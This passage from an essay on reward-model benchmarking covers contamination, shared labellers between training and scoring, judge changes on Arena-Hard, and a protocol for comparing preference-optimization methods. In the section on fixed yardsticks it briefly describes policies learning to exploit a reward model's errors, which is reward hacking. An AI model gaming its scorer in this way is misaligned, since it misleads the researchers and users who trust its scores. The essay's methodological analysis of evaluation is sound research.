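Version 0.2 removed 92% of the matching training prompts but only about a third of the matches on the benchmark side, so it still overlaps with the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues found that retraining on cleaned data slightly raised RewardBench scores, although removing contamination would normally lower them. The 8B model went from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27B model from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every pair with a matching prompt gave almost the same results. They guess that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's. Gains this small could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from one training run.

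The overlap may have had little effect because only the prompts matched. The training pairs had different responses, written by Llama and labelled by ArmoRM, so a reward model could not memorize the benchmark's answers from them. The overlap is confirmed, but this case gives no evidence that it inflated the scores. An overlap that included the responses and labels would be more serious.

For a yardstick, the more worrying overlap is between its training data and the prompts researchers use to compare policies. Suppose a reward model learned from a public preference pair to score one response highly, and one of the policies trained on the same pair. Given that prompt again, the policy may reproduce the response and score well. Fang's experiment may have this kind of overlap, between its test prompts and UltraRM's training data.

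*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds a reward-model benchmark partly from PKU-SafeRLHF, using validation data, which developers usually leave out of training. The paper claims only that this reduces the risk of overlap with training data. Anyone can train on a public validation set, and reward-model developers now collect data widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, drew on more than 40 sources.

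### Labels from a common source

A policy can learn a scorer's preferences without receiving a score from it, if both were trained on the same labels. SimPO's training data shows how widely one labeller's preferences can spread. For the Llama 3 Instruct experiments, the starting policy wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a small public model that compares responses in pairs, chose the best and the worst. The SimPO team later repeated the experiment with ArmoRM as the labeller. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for six of the methods.

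| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | +9.0 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 48.0% | +6.9 |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | +7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | +11.2 |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | +1.0 |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 38.1% | +9.6 |

Changing the labeller made a bigger difference to SimPO than changing the method from DPO to SimPO. It also moved ORPO from well behind KTO to clearly ahead. (The team used new settings for SimPO in the second experiment, so the labels may not account for all of its gain.)

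GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in both experiments, so these gains reflect more than ArmoRM's agreement with its own preferences. The labels and judge were more closely related in the experiments that started from base models. Those experiments used UltraFeedback's original labels, which *FocalPO* (2025) notes come from GPT-4, so GPT-4 models supplied both the training labels and the evaluation judgments. Li and colleagues count models from the same family as related, and found such links to be common in work that uses AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

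The SimPO team published its relabelled data, and others now train on it. *FocalPO* uses the ArmoRM set for Llama 3, and *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) uses the same set, plus an ArmoRM set for Gemma 2 and a third set for Mistral. Both papers evaluate their policies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Rescoring those policies with ArmoRM would partly measure how well each method had learned ArmoRM's labels.

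Switching to Skywork v0.1 or v0.2 would not solve this. ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the first Skywork dataset, or 73%, and most of them remained in v0.2. Skywork scores therefore largely reflect ArmoRM's labels, even though the two models have different developers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also started its data collection from the v0.2 pairs, but human annotators checked that starting set, which should have weakened ArmoRM's influence.

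### What the safeguards catch

No single safeguard covers all of these problems.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for labels, training, selection and final scoring | Direct fitting to the final scorer | Biases that all the models share | Tracing each model's data and base |
| Several scorers of different lineage | Gains that depend on one scorer | Biases that all the scorers share | No clear answer when they disagree |
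| Private or new prompts | Lucky selection and overlap with training data | Errors of the scorer that appear on any prompt | Collecting and checking prompts again and again |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Abilities lost in training | The quality of open-ended answers | Little beyond computing |
| Human evaluation | Responses that the scorer overrates and people don't | Faults that raters overlook | Money and time |

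The strongest argument is for using different models to label, select and score. In the leakage experiment, the same student models did much better or worse depending on whether their own teacher judged them. But truly separate models are hard to find. Suppose a team labels with ArmoRM, selects with Skywork v0.2 and scores with INF-ORM. These three models are related, because INF-ORM's training data derives from Skywork's, and Skywork's derives mostly from ArmoRM's labels. The team could discover this by reading the model pages for ten minutes, provided the developers had documented their data.

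Adding a second scorer takes little extra work and is worthwhile, and the earlier tests with Stackelberg shaping show how much a gain can depend on the scorer. But agreement between scorers is less informative when they are less independent.

New prompts remove the roughly 3 points that a lucky choice can add. They are most useful when researchers can't see them. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes a public contest to predict people's votes, run in 2024 by the group behind Chatbot Arena. The group released more than 55,000 conversations for training and kept 25,000 hidden for the final test. Even a hidden set gradually becomes less reliable if entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores, because they can pick whichever submission scores best.

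*RewardBench 2* instead published prompts that were mostly unreleased until then. A further reason the paper gives for this choice is that if a benchmark reuses prompts from popular tests of language models, contamination can produce some of the correlation between benchmark scores and results on those tests. However, developers can train on the new prompts as soon as they are published, so the risk of contamination returns.

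SimPO training can raise a model's chat scores while making it worse at tasks with checkable answers. Llama 3 Instruct solved 68.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. After SimPO training with PairRM labels, it solved 50.7%, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 44.7%. DPO training lowered the GSM8K score by a similar amount, to 49.8%. Users complained about such losses after the SimPO team released its models, and the team found that a higher learning rate improved chat scores but reduced performance on GSM8K and general knowledge. A mismatch in the chat template might explain some of the drop.

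The choice of test can determine which version of a method a team keeps. With ArmoRM labels, adding a supervised loss to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. A team tuning on AlpacaEval 2 alone would discard the version with the added loss, though a team building a mathematics tutor might prefer it.

Of the safeguards in the table, only human evaluation checks the scorer against people's judgments of the responses a trained policy writes. AlpacaFarm's human raters saw no improvement where the simulated annotators had reported a ten-point gain. Reading the responses oneself also helps. The *RLHF roundup* describes a set of PPO models that its writer helped train as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", although they scored well on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

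### When the yardstick changes

Replacing a yardstick limits how closely methods can become tuned to it, but makes older results harder to use. Arena-Hard v0.1 is an extreme example because the change was forced when OpenAI retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo used as the judge in the SimPO study. Qu and colleagues therefore re-evaluated the SimPO team's released Llama 3 base models with GPT-4.1 as judge, on the v0.1 prompts and on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The table gives win rates against an early GPT-4 on v0.1 and against o3-mini on v2.0. "Starting model" means the model after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

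| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo | v0.1, GPT-4.1 | v2.0, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.3% | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 5.8% | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 17.2% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 17.8% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 12.5% | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Every method improved the starting model under the old judge but made it worse under the new one. The correlation between the two v0.1 rankings is close to zero.

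These results don't establish that all the methods were merely tuned to GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, because most of the change in the rankings comes from the starting model and CPO. Among the other seven, the rank correlation between the judges is 0.82, with SimPO first and SLiC-HF last under both. A simple bias against long answers can't explain the change either, because in the original study the starting model wrote the shortest answers and CPO the longest. The answers may also have changed, since the new evaluation may not have generated them exactly as the old one did. A 23-point rise for an unchanged model is large enough to raise suspicion about the procedure as well as the judge.

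*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar problem. It used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the Arena-Hard judge, and its results differed substantially from SimPO's. Without human ratings of the same answers, we can't tell from either re-evaluation which judge agreed more closely with people.

A public reward model has an advantage here because no company can retire a copy that researchers have downloaded. Researchers can keep the old yardstick when they add a new one. Papers would report both for a year or so, and someone would score a few well-known methods with each so that readers could connect the old results with the new. In the Arena-Hard case, rescoring saved copies of the original responses would have settled whether the judge or the procedure caused the reversal.

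When an old and a new reward model disagree about a method, the new model's scores should count for more if the method was developed with the old one. If the method was never tuned on either, being newer is not a reason to trust the new model more.

### The case for keeping a yardstick fixed

The strongest defence of a fixed yardstick is that heavy reuse does less harm than statistical theory would suggest. The best evidence comes from image classification, where researchers tuned models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets using the original procedures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and gains in accuracy on the old set corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. The researchers concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images rather than years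 of reuse.

Shared errors help explain this result. Similar classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so ρ is high and little independent noise affects which one is selected. RLHF methods that start from the same policy should benefit in the same way. A fixed yardstick also makes it harder for researchers to choose a scorer that favors their method in each paper, a practice that may be more dangerous than slow overfitting to a common scorer.

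This defence works well for choosing among a modest number of settings. It does not carry over to training on the scorer or on its labels, because a policy can write any text, and a reward model gives some bad texts high scores. A policy trained on those scores can learn to produce such texts. An ImageNet classifier, by contrast, picks from 1,000 labels, and people have already decided which label is right for each image, so a wrong answer counts as correct only if the image was mislabelled.

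A reward model also provides more feedback. A classifier's developer typically learns one accuracy figure per attempt, whereas anyone with a reward model's weights can score unlimited text on any prompt and calculate how to change a policy to raise the score.

Repeating the ImageNet check with new prompts but the same reward model would give false reassurance, because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model will also exploit it on the new prompts, and the ranking will look stable. The check needs a new source of judgement, ideally human raters.

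Light optimization may still be safe, since gold scores in Gao's experiments rose before they fell. But the yardstick's own scores can't show when more optimization has started to make a method's outputs worse.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new method, N, is better than DPO when both start from the same policy.

1. The team writes down the measure before training anything, here the share of prompts on which N's response beats DPO's. It lists the base model, data and label source of every reward model it plans to use. If ArmoRM labelled the training pairs, ArmoRM and Skywork v0.2 can't be final scorers.
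2. It collects 2,000 prompts and removes any that overlap with the training data it can inspect. It sets 500 aside for choosing settings and locks away 1,500 for the final test.
3. It trains both methods on the same pairs, with 12 settings each, and picks each method's best setting with a selection scorer on the 500 prompts. It then retrains both winners with three random seeds, because a single run can be lucky too.
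4. It generates responses to the 1,500 prompts with the same temperature and length limit, and scores them with two reward models that played no earlier part. It does not go back and change the settings.
5. It compares both policies with the starting model on mathematics, code and factual questions.
6. People who don't know which method wrote which response compare 500 pairs on randomly chosen test prompts.
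7. The team publishes the responses, scores, settings tried and exact scorer versions.

Suppose N wins 54% of the final prompts with one scorer and 53% with the other. The standard error is 1.3 points, so neither lead is probably due to sampling luck alone. Both leads should also appear with all three seeds. If N had won 57% on the selection prompts, the team would leave that figure out of its conclusion.

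If people prefer N in 51% of the 500 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 55%, which is compatible with both the scorers' result and no difference. The team should report that two reward models slightly favour N and that the human test was too small to confirm it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 53%, the team would need about 2,200 human comparisons, which would cost roughly $650 at AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices. If N also solved noticeably fewer mathematics problems than DPO, the team should report that next to the win rate, since some readers will care more about mathematics.
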